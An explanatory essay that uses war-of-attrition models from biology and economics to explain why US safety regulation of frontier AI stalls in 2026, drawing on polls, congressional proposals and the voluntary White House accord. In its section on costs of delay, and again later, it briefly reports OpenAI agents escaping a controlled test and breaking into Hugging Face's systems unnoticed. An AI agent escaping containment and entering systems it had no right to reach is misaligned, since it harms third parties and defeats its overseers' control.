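# Why safety regulation of frontier AI can be delayed even when everyone involved wants it

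## Who wants frontier AI regulated, and who would pay for it?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Safety regulation would set binding rules for how these companies test, secure and release their models, and perhaps for how fast they build the next ones. The European Union and a few American states, such as California, have passed such laws. The United States Congress has not, although the heads of the leading companies have asked for rules and most Americans tell pollsters they want them.

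Economists model standoffs like this as a war of attrition, a contest in which waiting hurts each side and the side that gives in first leaves the other the better outcome. In 1991 Alberto Alesina and Allan Drazen used the model to explain why countries put off budget reforms that everyone accepted. Applying it to frontier AI assumes that everyone involved wants the rules. A good deal of evidence from events and polls in the autumn of 2026 shows that this is only partly true.

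### Washington's first answer

On 12 September 2026 several heads of AI companies, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk, called for more government oversight (Associated Press, *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation*, 2026). Amodei had prompted the calls with an essay in favour of pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up.

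President Donald Trump responded to the warnings within a day. Speaking in Ireland on the Sunday, he blamed them on "negative forces" and said "Whoever wins AI wins", according to Basu (2026), in *Washington's AI paralysis*. On the Monday he called the efforts to limit the technology a "conspiracy" and said the country needed only a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said he would recall members for a vote "if we had the solution", but he warned against rules that Congress did not yet understand and asked for a summit instead. House Democrats arranged a private meeting for Tuesday the 15th to discuss what to do.

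John Thune, the Republican Senate majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, were already drafting a bill together, and they discussed it on the Saturday night. But when Trump hosted company heads for lunch at the White House on 29 September, the result was voluntary commitments in place of federal rules, and Johnson promised "steady hands" and no legislation, according to the headlines of Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

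Congress's general difficulty in passing legislation explains part of the delay in regulating AI, but not why Congress sometimes acts quickly. Senator Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, asked reporters whether Congress had balanced a budget, or even passed one, and why anyone then expected it to get AI done. The Associated Press reports that a bipartisan Senate group recommended in 2024 that the country spend at least $32 billion over three years on AI and its safeguards, with little follow-up, and that a bill on children's online safety has stalled repeatedly. It also reports that a Republican White House acted within weeks with a Democratic-led Congress in the 2008 financial crisis, and with a Democratic-led House when COVID-19 struck.

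### What each party can do that the others cannot

An AI company's staff know how they trained a system, what it did in testing and which safeguards failed. The company can hold back a release immediately, without a vote or a court order, but it cannot make its rivals do the same. If Anthropic postpones a model, OpenAI and Google can still release theirs.

Governments can force unwilling companies to comply. Only a legislature or an agency acting under its authority can fine a company that ignores a safety test, and only a government can negotiate with China or change the antitrust law that makes competitors nervous about making agreements with each other. In the United States, Congress writes federal law, the president may veto it, and the states pass their own laws. All of them depend heavily on the companies to learn what the models can do.

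Standards bodies write agreed technical specifications, which laws may rely on. The best known is the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and CEN and CENELEC do similar work in Europe. A statute can order a company to test a model for dangerous capabilities, but somebody has to specify which tests to run, how to run them and what result counts as a failure, so that two inspectors would reach the same verdict on the same model. Standards bodies can settle these details in a form that many countries accept. They cannot make anyone comply, and they draw many of their experts from the companies that a standard would constrain.

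Voters differ from the other three parties because they cannot write a rule or a test. The polls still matter because voters determine how much political support politicians lose by acting or by not acting.

### Wanting some rule

Nearly all Americans want some kind of AI regulation. The Quinnipiac University Poll, in *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that 91% of adults thought it very or somewhat important for the country to establish guardrails for AI. Navigator Research, in *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that 66% wanted more regulation, up six points since December 2025, and 12% wanted less. Even among Republicans (61%) and people who love the technology (57%), a majority wanted more, though a sceptic might discount Navigator's figures because it is a progressive organisation.

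Pollsters without that leaning found much the same. In a survey of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, 64% of respondents, and 54% of Republicans, thought AI was developing too quickly, while 8% of respondents thought it was developing too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). An October Reuters/Ipsos survey, quoted in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026), found that most voters want the government to write new regulations. Matt Levendusky of the Annenberg Public Policy Center finds the lack of polarization striking, given how the parties divide on almost everything else.

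The company heads also want some rule, or have declared so in public. So do senators of both parties.

But some of the people with the most influence over regulation do not want it. Trump opposes binding federal rules and has made AI development a centrepiece of his economic programme. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and several Silicon Valley investors argue for a hands-off approach. Johnson is open to a rule in principle but is in no hurry to find one. Roughly one in ten members of the public oppose regulation.

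Basu points out that any meaningful regulation would have to survive the president's veto, and considers consensus on federal rules almost unimaginable before early 2029. If one actor can block a law and prefers to have none, the delay there is a veto, not a war of attrition in which each side holds out for another to accept the burden. A war of attrition can at most describe the conflicts between companies, between Congress and the companies, and between governments. It applies to the White House only if the White House would accept rules that placed little burden on it. Trump's readiness to sign a voluntary deal suggests that he objects to bearing the burden of a binding rule as much as to safety measures themselves, though one lunch is thin evidence for that.

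### Wanting a particular rule

People agree less about which rule to adopt and who should enforce it. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reported a December 2025 Fox News survey in which eight in ten registered voters favoured a careful approach, but there was little agreement on who should regulate. Ten months later, Navigator Research asked people to pick up to three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI. Independent experts outside government and industry came first with 48%, followed by a new federal agency with 33%, and AI companies and an international organisation with 21% each. People are also divided over which party they trust more on AI: in Labow's figures, 23% chose the Democrats, 21% the Republicans, and 39% neither.

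The proposals in Congress spread just as widely. In mid-September they included:

- a ban on superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability) and a pause on advanced development, with prison terms of up to 20 years for violators, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar;
- a duty on companies to test for catastrophic risks and report them, from Thune and Klobuchar;
- a "kill switch" requirement, under which developers must be able to shut their systems down, from the Republican senator John Kennedy;
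- a select committee with subpoena power, from the Democratic senator Ruben Gallego.

A supporter of one of these proposals may well prefer the present lack of rules to another proposal. Someone who thinks only a pause would be enough might see a reporting duty as a way for Congress to appear to be acting, while Thune wants guardrails that do not harm the country's position in the AI race. Basu adds that the proposals do not closely match what the companies are asking for.

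Investors allied with Trump see the safety alarms as a ploy by the dominant firms to lock in favourable regulation. As in other industries, a testing regime or a licence costs a large and a small firm roughly the same in staff and paperwork, so a company with billions in revenue hardly notices it while a start-up may not survive it. The rule then protects the incumbents from competition, whatever its other effects.

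An AI company might call for regulation because it is worried about safety or because it wants to keep out competitors. The specific rules it supports are better evidence of its motives than the call itself. Support for duties that fall only on the largest developers would weaken the suspicion that it wants to keep out competitors, since the incumbents would pay for them. Support for a licence that every newcomer must obtain would strengthen that suspicion. Even if the suspicion is wrong, a legislator who holds it will distrust any draft the companies propose. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 74% of respondents have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

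### Wanting a rule at one's own expense

Pollsters can get very different answers depending on whether the question mentions a downside of regulation, and on who would bear it. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% supported making companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed AI development, and 9% opposed it. About three quarters wanted development slowed, or stopped until someone could evaluate the safety of the systems. These answers are weak evidence that respondents would make sacrifices themselves, because the downside in the question is slower AI development, and few respondents develop AI.

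Public support for putting safety first seems weaker when the question brings in China. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey of 1,277 adults, 73% said developing AI safely and responsibly was more important, while 23% chose staying ahead of the rest of the world (Lange 2026, *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). Yet 69% of respondents in the Quinnipiac survey also agreed that staying ahead of China was important, and Bloomberg's account, carried by Claims Journal as *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), notes that it is unclear how they rank the two goals. In a Politico poll that tested the trade-off more directly, 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents still split on whether it would be acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind (Goddard 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*). The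 pollsters asked different samples different questions, so the gap between 73% and an even split is only suggestive, but its direction is what one would expect if many people want safety more than speed and still do not want to lose the race.

Americans already feel one cost of AI directly, in their electricity bills, and they act on it. In the Quinnipiac survey, 72% would oppose a new data centre in their own community, up from 65% in March. But only 21% place AI among the five issues that the president and Congress should put first. That share has tripled since December 2025, but inflation and the cost of living stand at 61%. A politician can reasonably conclude from these figures that voters approve of AI rules but will seldom decide their vote on them.

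The companies' own record shows the same gap between wanting a rule and accepting its burdens. Sacks answers their appeals by telling them to slow themselves down. If Anthropic and OpenAI think the frontier is moving too fast, he argues, they can slow down without a law that forces their competitors to do the same. Amodei has promised to slow the development of Anthropic's most advanced models. But four days after the appeals, a TechRadar opinion piece, *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*, observed that no company had said which forthcoming model would arrive later as a result. The companies can fairly reply that one slowing alone would lose its place while the frontier moved on, which is why they want a rule that makes everyone slow down at once, but this reply concedes that they are free to slow down without one.

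### The costs of acting

The costs differ in kind from party to party, and this makes them hard to trade against one another.

- A company that slows down or submits to strict testing may lose its lead, and with it customers, investors and the researchers who want to work on the best models. It has to hire compliance staff and give up engineers' time to inspectors. It also takes on legal exposure, because a written safety commitment is something that a plaintiff can later accuse it of breaking, and a test report is a document that a court can demand.
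- An elected government that imposes rules risks blame for lost growth or jobs. Trump presents AI as an engine of investment and employment, and Lange notes that data-centre construction is boosting the economy. If growth then falters, or a Chinese company takes the lead, opponents will know whom to accuse. The accidents that a rule prevents, meanwhile, are invisible. Officials can also draw blame for a clumsy rule, the danger that Johnson cites for going slowly.
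- For a standards body, and for the outside evaluators who would run its tests, the costs are mostly time and money. Competent testers are scarce, large models are expensive to test, and the experts on a committee have other jobs. A body that publishes a test early also stakes its reputation on a method that the next generation of models may make useless.

When one company or country pays to make AI safer, others benefit too. Rivals can copy a company's method for testing whether a model can break into computer networks, and a country's law that makes models safer benefits people in every country that uses them.

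Delay also harms some parties more than others. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. Lange describes OpenAI's disclosure that the agents had escaped a controlled test and entered the other company's systems without either company noticing at first. Hugging Face suffered part of the damage from an insufficiently tested system, though it had no say in the testing. A party deciding whether to hold out considers how much delay harms itself, which can be much less than it harms the public.

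Suppose, for illustration, that a rule would be worth 10 to each of three parties, and that whoever acts first must pay 6 to bring it about. Acting leaves that party 4 better off than if the rule never came, so any of them would rather act than accept permanent deadlock. But a party that waits while another acts gets the full 10. Each can therefore sincerely want the rule, ask for it in public, and still hold back for a while to see whether another will pay. If acting cost 25, no party would do it alone, although the three together would still come out 5 ahead, so they would need an agreement to split the cost.

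## How does a war of attrition work?

In the example of three parties and a rule worth 10 to each, the party that acts ends up with 4 and each of the others with 10. The war of attrition models how long each party waits, hoping another will act first.

The players are the parties who could end the standoff. A player concedes by accepting the worse of two outcomes, such as the larger share of a reform's cost. The prize is the gap between the two outcomes, here 10 − 4 = 6. It is smaller than the value of the rule because the loser gets the rule too. The cost of delay is a player's own loss in each month that nobody concedes.

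### From animal displays to public goods

The biologist John Maynard Smith introduced the game in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts* (1974) to explain contests in which animals display at each other without fighting until one gives way. Two birds, for example, may want a territory too small for both. The prize is the difference between breeding there and breeding in the next best place. Both birds lose the same amount of breeding time while they display, whichever one wins.

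Maynard Smith asked how long natural selection would make an animal persist in a contest, and showed that no fixed length of time is stable. If every animal gave up after exactly ten minutes, one that held on for eleven would win every contest. But contests can't keep getting longer, because once the effort of a typical contest outweighs half the value of the prize, an animal that retreats at once does better than the average contestant, who wins only half the time. A population can be stable if its animals persist for unpredictable lengths of time, with short waits common and long ones rare.

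He also argued that an animal gains nothing by revealing how long it means to go on. If announcing an intention could settle a contest, every contestant would announce that it would go on for ever. His best evidence was a 1968 study of Siamese fighting fish, in which contests varied widely in length and the eventual winner and loser behaved alike until close to the end. That fits his argument, but he still thought the predictions needed experiments.

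Ten years later, *Dragon-slaying and ballroom dancing*, by the economists Bliss and Nalebuff (1984), applied the same logic to public goods, which benefit everyone once somebody supplies them. If one person slays a dragon, for example, the whole village is safe. In the model, everyone values the good equally, but each person has a different cost of supplying it and knows only their own. People with higher costs wait longer, so the person with the lowest cost acts first. The delay identifies this person without anyone having to report a cost honestly, but everyone goes without the good in the meantime. Bilodeau and Slivinski's *Toilet Cleaning and Department Chairing* (1994) gives everyday examples, such as getting up at night for a crying baby.

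### How long two players wait

Suppose two parties must divide a reform's cost of 10. The one that concedes pays 8 and the other pays 2, so the gap, g, is 6. The cost of delay, c, is 1 per month for each party.

Consider party A, which must decide whether to concede now or wait a little longer. Let λ be the rate, per month, at which party B concedes. Over a short time dt, waiting costs A c × dt. With probability λ × dt, B concedes in that time and A is better off by g. A is indifferent between waiting and conceding when the two are equal:

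c = λ × g, so λ = c/g.

Both sides can go on waiting, with some chance of conceding at any moment, only if each concedes at exactly the rate c/g. If B conceded faster, A would always do better to wait, and B would be holding out against a rival that was never going to give in. If B conceded more slowly, A would give up at once, and B would have no reason to concede.

With these numbers, each party concedes at a rate of one-sixth per month. The standoff ends when either party concedes, so it ends at a rate of one-third per month, and the expected delay is three months. In general, the expected delay is g/(2c).

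Each party expects to lose as much by waiting as it expects to gain. It has an even chance of paying 8 or 2, which averages 5, and it expects to lose another 3 by waiting. The total is 8, the same as it would have paid by conceding on the first day.

The expected wait depends only on the ratio of the gap to the cost of delay. If the cost of delay falls by half, the expected wait doubles to six months. If the gap and the cost of delay both double, the wait doesn't change, as Levin (2004) points out in *Wars of Attrition*, a set of Stanford lecture notes. If the loser pays 6 and the winner 4, the gap falls to 2 and the expected wait falls to one month.

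The wait varies a great deal around its average. In the example, the chance that the standoff lasts longer than t months is e^(−t/3), which is 37% for three months, 14% for six and 2% for a year. Because the rate of conceding is constant, the expected remaining wait is still three months however long the standoff has already lasted. This is a feature of the simplest version, and it no longer holds if the harm from delay grows over time or if the players are unsure how much delay hurts their rivals.

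That uncertainty also offers a more natural way to interpret the randomness. If a government's rivals cannot tell how much delay hurts it, they cannot predict when it will give in, so the timing looks much like chance to them even though the government does not choose it at random.

### More than two players

With N players, one concession is still enough to end the standoff. Each player now gains if any of the N − 1 others concedes, so it is indifferent when (N − 1) × λ × g = c. Each therefore concedes at the rate c/((N − 1)g). Adding up all N players gives an expected delay of

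(N − 1)/N × g/c.

This agrees with the waiting times in *The War of Attrition in the Limit of Infinitely Many Players* (2012) for the first round of a many-player game. In the three-party example the gap is also 6. If each month costs each party 1, the expected delay is four months with three parties and five months with six.

| Players | Rate at which each concedes, per month | Expected delay | Players' total loss from waiting |
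|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/6 | 3 months | 6 |
| 3 | 1/12 | 4 months | 12 |
| 6 | 1/30 | 5 months | 30 |

Having six potential volunteers instead of two does not shorten the delay, because each has more people to rely on and so concedes much less often. The delay never exceeds g/c, which is six months here, but the players' combined loss from waiting grows with their number, because more of them wait.

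These figures assume that the players are identical. If their costs differ, a larger group is more likely to include somebody who can do the job at low cost, which works in the other direction. *Multiple-Player War of Attrition with Asymmetric Private Values* (Li, 2023) restates Bliss and Nalebuff's finding that, in very large groups, the share of the good's value lost by waiting settles at the lowest cost any member could have, as a fraction of that value. If that cost is a fifth of what the good is worth to each person, the group loses a fifth of the value however large it becomes. It loses nothing only if somebody might be able to do the job at no cost.

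Li also finds that when players differ, the one with the lower cost or the greater impatience acts first, other things equal. A player also acts sooner if the others believe it values the good highly. The others then wait longer, expecting it to act, so it has less to gain by waiting. If this carries over to frontier AI, a company's reputation for caring about safety would give its rivals a reason to wait for it to act first.

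### When one side concedes at once

The same game has other equilibria in which nobody waits. Suppose A is sure that B will never concede. A can only lose by waiting, so it concedes on the first day. B loses nothing by planning never to concede, because A's immediate concession means B never has to wait. The roles could also be reversed. The rules of the game do not favour either of these equilibria over the other or over the equilibrium with delay.

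Sometimes a custom settles the contest. Maynard Smith noted that rational contestants would toss a coin and the loser would leave at once, and he showed that animals can reach a similar result by using any difference that both can see. He cites an experiment in which the zoologist Hans Kummer left a male and a female hamadryas baboon together for 15 minutes while a second male watched. Once let in, the second male avoided a conflict and left the first in possession. With a different female and the males' roles reversed, the first arrival again kept her. Both males could use the order of arrival to settle who gave way, even though arriving first does not make a baboon stronger. Nalebuff and Riley (1985) later showed that when the contestants also have private information, even a visible difference that does not affect the payoffs can support very unequal behaviour.

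Where no custom exists, economists look for a reason why one player should be the one to give in. In the equilibrium with delay, the player who values the prize less can, oddly, be more likely to win. In Levin's example, waiting costs each player 1 a month, and winning is worth 5 to A and 10 to B. Each must concede at the rate that keeps the other indifferent between waiting and conceding, so A concedes at a rate of 1/10 a month and B at 1/5. A therefore wins two times out of three. Levin suggests that it may be more realistic for A to drop out immediately.

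A little doubt about the players' character is enough to bring that about. Suppose each player has a 1% chance of being the kind that never concedes. The longer one player holds out, the more the other suspects it is of that kind. An ordinary player has no reason to continue once it is certain that its opponent will never concede, so an ordinary A and an ordinary B must both be sure to have conceded by the same date. At the rates above, B would be sure to have conceded after about 23 months and A after about 46. For the dates to match, A has to concede on the first day with a probability of 90%. This probability approaches 100% as the chance of a stubborn player shrinks.

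A time limit has a similar effect. Bilodeau and Slivinski consider people who will benefit from a public service only until some future date. For each of them there comes a moment after which volunteering is no longer worthwhile. Everyone knows whose moment comes last, and that nobody else will volunteer after a certain point, so the others wait for that person. Reasoning backwards from that point, that person does best to volunteer at once. Other things equal, the volunteer is the person with the highest ratio of benefit to cost, or the one who will enjoy the service longest. For example, a professor about to retire is less likely to become department chair than a younger colleague.

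This result holds even if the volunteers disagree about how to do the job, as long as each would still rather leave it to anyone else. If someone would rather do the job than let a particular rival do it, the game is no longer a war of attrition, and people may rush to act first. An AI company is in this position if it would rather write the rules itself than follow rules a rival drafted.

Some results make it difficult to use the model to explain delay. *Instant Exit from the Asymmetric War of Attrition* (Myatt, 2005) studies players who do not know exactly how much the prize is worth to each other. It selects an equilibrium in three ways, and in each the player perceived as weaker gives up at the start, even if that player values the prize more. Myatt concludes that the war of attrition cannot by itself explain why concessions come late. *The impact of perceived strength in the war of attrition*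 (Myatt, 2025) again finds that small differences in perceived strength have a large effect.

The objection is strong, but Myatt himself describes its limits. The weaker player gives up instantly only when the chance of a stubborn opponent is tiny, and otherwise gives up quickly. Players who seem almost equally strong still fight. The model therefore explains a long standoff better when nobody can confidently say which rival is stronger than when delay plainly hurts one side more. In the second case the weaker side should concede early, and if it does not, something else, such as a veto, is probably holding up the reform.

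### Why harm to outsiders does not shorten the wait

The expected delay, g/(2c), depends on the players' own cost of delay, not on harm to anyone else. Suppose each month without the reform costs the public 100. The two parties still wait three months on average, so the public loses 300 while they dispute which of them should pay an extra 6. Public harm shortens the wait only to the extent that it reaches the players, for example through lawsuits, lost customers or lost votes. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the damage to Hugging Face raised OpenAI's cost of delay only as much as OpenAI expected to pay for it.

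Even a risk of disaster that would hurt both sides may not lead either to concede in time. *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation* (Sorokin and Winter, 2026) studies a contest in which a disaster that neither side controls may strike before anyone concedes. The parties' payoffs don't include damage to outsiders, so that damage doesn't affect when they concede. When the parties have more to gain from winning, they hold out longer, and disaster is more likely to come first.

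A simple version shows why. Let disaster arrive at a rate of h per month, and let it cost each player D more than conceding would. The cost of delay is then h × D, and the two players together concede at a rate of 2hD/g. The probability that disaster comes before a concession is

h / (h + 2hD/g) = g / (g + 2D).

With a gap of 6 and a loss of 60, the probability of disaster is 6/126, or about 5%. It doesn't depend on the rate h, because if the technology becomes twice as dangerous per month, the players concede twice as fast. Sorokin and Winter find the same independence in their more general model. An outsider who would lose 6,000 in the disaster faces the same 5%, although that loss would justify far more caution. This assumes that both players judge the danger correctly. If they underestimate it, they hold out longer and the probability is higher.

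### How it differs from the prisoner's dilemma, chicken and the volunteer's dilemma

In the **prisoner's dilemma**, each player does better by refusing to cooperate whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. The three-party example becomes a game of this kind if acting costs 25 instead of 6. No party would then ever act alone, so waiting does not help, and an agreement to split the cost has to be enforceable. In a war of attrition, a player would rather concede than let the standoff last forever. Which game an AI company or a government is in depends on whether it would act if it knew that nobody else ever would.

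The game of **chicken** is named after a contest in which two drivers race towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. Each would rather swerve than crash, just as a player in a war of attrition would rather concede than wait for ever. But the players in chicken choose once and at the same time. The game becomes a war of attrition if they can watch each other and put off the choice, but waiting harms them.

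The sociologist Andreas Diekmann introduced the **volunteer's dilemma** in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985). Each member of a group decides once whether to volunteer. If at least one does, everyone benefits, but only the volunteers give anything up. Diekmann notes that, unlike in other social traps, no choice is best whatever the others do. Suppose everyone gains 10 if anyone volunteers, and each volunteer gives up 6. Each player is then indifferent about volunteering when there is a 60% chance that nobody else will. In that case, the chance that nobody volunteers is 36% with two players, 46% with three and 54% with six. Each player expects to get 4, the same as by volunteering for certain, just as a player in a war of attrition expects to do no better than by conceding on the first day.

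In both games, a larger group makes each member less willing to act. The group in a volunteer's dilemma has only one chance and may never get the reform, whereas in the basic war of attrition somebody eventually concedes and the reform comes late.

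## Why would a reform that everyone accepts be put off?

A government that covers a large deficit by borrowing and printing money has to stop eventually, and everyone can see this. Waiting makes the repair more expensive, because the debt grows and inflation does damage in the meantime. A ruler who cared only about the average citizen would balance the budget at once, so Alesina and Drazen (1991), in *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?*, asked why governments still wait. They were unconvinced by the explanation that countries wait until things get really bad. Anyone can foresee the deterioration, so the countries that delay would have to be more irrational than the rest.

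"Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?" by Alesina and Drazen attributes the delay to differences between citizens. Every group wants the deficit closed, but each wants another group to pay for it. The paper's examples include France in the 1920s, where left and right agreed that the budget had to balance but fought over whose taxes should rise.

### A deficit and two groups

In the model, a shock cuts a government's tax revenue. Until the country agrees on a reform, the government covers a fraction γ of its spending, including interest, with wasteful taxes and borrows the rest abroad. The main wasteful tax is inflation. Printing money takes purchasing power from everyone who holds it, and high, unpredictable inflation does further harm. Interest payments grow with the debt, and the wasteful taxes rise with them. The reform, or stabilization, raises ordinary taxes enough to stop the debt growing.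 Alesina and Drazen assume for simplicity that ordinary taxes waste nothing.

The country consists of two groups, and either can block a reform. Until the reform happens, each group pays half of the wasteful taxes and also suffers damage of θ for each unit of wasteful tax, so a group with a higher θ loses more from delay. Each group knows its own θ but only the probability of each possible value of its rival's.

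The reform can happen only when one group concedes. That group then pays a share α of the new taxes, where α is more than half, and the other group pays 1 − α. The groups do not negotiate the size of α and contest only which of them will pay it. Conceding may mean signing an agreement, letting a new government rule by decree, or no longer obstructing the winner of an election.

### When a group concedes

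A group concedes at the moment when the expected gain from waiting a little longer has fallen to the cost of waiting. Alesina and Drazen write this as

[−f(θ)/F(θ) × 1/T′(θ)] × (2α − 1)/r = γ(θ + ½ − α).

- T(θ) is the date at which a group with damage θ concedes. Its slope, T′(θ), is negative because groups that suffer more concede earlier.
- F(θ) is the probability that the rival's damage is below θ, and f(θ) is how densely the rival's possible values cluster around θ.
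- The bracket as a whole is the rate at which the rival concedes at that moment, given that it has not conceded yet. It plays the part that λ played in the simple game.
- (2α − 1)/r is the prize. The loser pays α and the winner 1 − α, so the winner saves a share 2α − 1 of the new taxes every year. Dividing by the interest rate r turns a saving that lasts for ever into a lump sum.
- γ(θ + ½ − α) is the cost of waiting. A waiting group suffers the damage θ and pays half of the wasteful taxes, but it puts off paying α. The factor γ applies to the damage and the taxes because wasteful taxes cover only that fraction of spending. It applies to α because the rest of the postponed bill comes back as extra debt.

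The size of the debt does not appear, because the prize and the cost of waiting both grow in proportion to it.

The prize is the same for both groups, but waiting hurts the group with the higher θ more, so that group gives up first. A group with the highest possible θ concedes on the first day, since no rival could be in a worse position. As time passes without a concession, each group can rule out the highest remaining values of θ for its rival, and it gives up when every value still possible for the rival lies below its own. *Who Adjusts and When?* (Alesina, Ardagna and Trebbi, 2006) points out that no visible event has to prompt the concession. A group may accept terms that it rejected years earlier only because it now knows that it is the weaker side.

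Suppose that each dollar of wasteful tax does between $0.50 and $1.50 of damage to a group, with every value in that range equally likely. Suppose also that the interest rate is 10% and that wasteful taxes cover half of spending. The condition then gives these dates.

| Damage from each dollar of wasteful tax (θ) | Concedes after, if the loser pays 80% | Concedes after, if the loser pays 60% |
|---|---|---|
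| $1.50 | at once | at once |
| $1.25 | 3.2 years | 0.9 years |
| $1.00 | 9.2 years | 2.5 years |
| $0.75 | 24.3 years | 6.2 years |
| Expected date of the reform | 7.7 years | 2.0 years |

Suppose that the loser's share is 80% and the two groups have a θ of $1.00 and $0.75. The group with the higher θ concedes after 9.2 years. If a reform on the first day would have cost a total of 100, the loser would have paid 80 and the winner 20. By the time the loser concedes, the damage, the wasteful taxes and the larger debt have raised its total to 106 and the winner's to 59, both in first-day values. Both groups would have done better if the loser had conceded at the start, but neither knew then which of them would lose, and each had a reasonable chance of paying 20.

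The concession dates hold if the loser can still afford its share. Alesina and Drazen also consider a final date after which the loser cannot afford it and the government imposes a harsh package on everyone. Groups that would have conceded shortly before that date wait for it instead, because a coin toss then gives them an even chance of paying the smaller share.

### What delay requires

The reform is delayed only if its burden is split unequally. If α is one half, the winner saves nothing and the left-hand side of the condition is zero. Waiting still hurts both groups, so they would agree to the reform at once.

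Delay also requires each group to be uncertain how much the other suffers from it. If everyone knew which group suffered more, that group would know it was going to lose and would concede on the first day to avoid the damage. It would still bear 80% of the burden, but the reform would not be delayed.

Delay can also occur when each party knows the other's cost of delay exactly, as in the earlier example, where two parties splitting a cost of 10 waited three months on average. Their costs of delay were equal, so neither was visibly the weaker, and neither could predict when the other would give in. Like the simple game, Alesina and Drazen's model has equilibria in which one group concedes at once. They set these aside because they wanted to show that delay was possible, and they did not claim that it was the only outcome.

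Martinelli and Escorza (2004), in *When Are Stabilizations Delayed?*, found that when delay plainly hurts one group more from the outset, conflict is less likely and the expected delay is shorter. If the groups share accurate information about the costs, there may be no delay. Similarly, Myatt found that the side perceived as weaker tends to give up at the start.

Frontier AI probably meets both requirements. A company that slows down alone bears nearly all of the competitive loss, and outsiders can only guess how much its board fears an accident or a lawsuit.

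### How unequal shares lengthen the wait

In the earlier example, moving from an 80–20 to a 60–40 split cut the gap from 6 to 2 and the expected delay from three months to one. If the loser's share is α, the gap in that example is 10 × (2α − 1) and the expected delay in months is half the gap. Each ten percentage points added to the loser's share therefore add a month, from no delay at 50–50 to five months when the loser's share is 100%.

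In Alesina and Drazen's model the effect is stronger because α appears on both sides of the condition. A larger share makes both winning more valuable and putting off payment more attractive. Moving from 80–20 to 60–40 in the table cuts the expected delay from 7.7 years to 2.0, about a quarter of its former length instead of a third.

Alesina and Drazen treat α as a rough measure of political polarization and predict that more polarized countries will delay reform for longer. Rodrik (1996), in *Understanding Economic Policy Reform*, offers a similar, loose interpretation, in which people have less reason to fear an unequal share of the costs where wealth is evenly spread and the government has a record of sharing costs fairly. He thinks this may help to explain why South Korea's politicians changed course at the first sign of a crisis, while Brazil came close to hyperinflation several times.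 But Alesina and Drazen (1989), in an earlier version of *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?*, warned that a correlation between political and economic instability does not show which causes the other.

If income inequality makes clear which group is weaker, the reform happens immediately. If the groups still cannot tell, greater inequality can lengthen the delay, because each group thinks it more likely that its rival is suffering badly and will soon give in. When inflation hurts poorer groups more, they are the ones who concede.

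For AI, this suggests that the content of a proposed rule affects how long the parties argue about it. None of the leading companies would gain much by holding out if a rule fell about equally on all of them, but each would have good reason to wait if the rule required one of them to open its systems to inspectors before the others did.

### Adaptation

People adapt to inflation, for example by indexing wages and rents to prices so that both rise automatically. Alesina and Drazen predict that countries with such arrangements will put off reform for longer, because delay hurts the groups less. They add that indexation may itself push prices up, which would tend to bring reform sooner.

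In the 80–20 case in the table, cutting every group's damage by a fifth lengthens the expected delay from 7.7 years to 10.9. In the simpler two-party game, if the parties adapt so that delay does them half as much harm, the wait doubles. Each party still expects to lose 3 by waiting, and outsiders who have not adapted suffer the harm for twice as long.

Adapting to a problem can also shift its burden onto others. Labán and Sturzenegger (1994), in *Distributional Conflict, Financial Adaptation and Delayed Stabilizations*, modelled a country in which the rich can protect their money from inflation better than the poor can. As the rich do so, inflation rises and hurts the poor more, and the poor eventually accept terms they had earlier rejected.

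Something similar could happen with AI. A large company can hire more security staff after an incident like the break-in at Hugging Face, and its customers may come to see such incidents as a normal risk. The companies and politicians who could agree on a rule would then feel less pressure to do so, even though smaller firms and the public, who have fewer defences, would be in as much danger as before.

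### Partial measures

In Alesina and Drazen's model, closing part of the deficit while the argument over the full reform goes on makes that reform come sooner. The government closes part of the deficit by raising γ, the share of its spending covered by wasteful taxes. This hurts both groups more now, but it also slows the growth of the debt and so of future damage. The slower growth does not affect the date of the reform, because the prize and the cost of waiting are both proportional to the debt and their ratio stays the same. The extra pain does affect the date, because it makes waiting harder to bear. In the 80–20 case, raising γ from a half to three quarters cuts the expected delay from 7.7 years to 5.1.

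The result depends on damage rising in proportion to the wasteful taxes. If damage rises faster, the slower growth of the debt can outweigh the extra pain. Groups that suffer little from delay then hold out longer, and if both groups suffer little, the partial measure postpones the full reform.

A partial measure brings full reform closer when it is uncomfortable for the people who have to agree to the reform. Conflicting state laws on AI might have this effect on the companies. A measure that relieves the companies delays reform, as indexation does.

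The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the voluntary deal from Trump's lunch with company heads, is the closest Washington has come to a partial measure. It commits six AI and chip companies to safety controls and audits, but it has no penalties and sets no limit on speed. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that race for a commercial prize and share the risk of a catastrophe. In the model, the Accord does not slow them, because each still gains as much as before by speeding up. Forcing every company to devote 25% of its computing power to safety research, up from 5%, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 54%, while a common limit on capability research lowers it to 4%. Gan took the 75% from a published scenario rather than estimating it, so the ranking of the policies is more reliable than the percentages.

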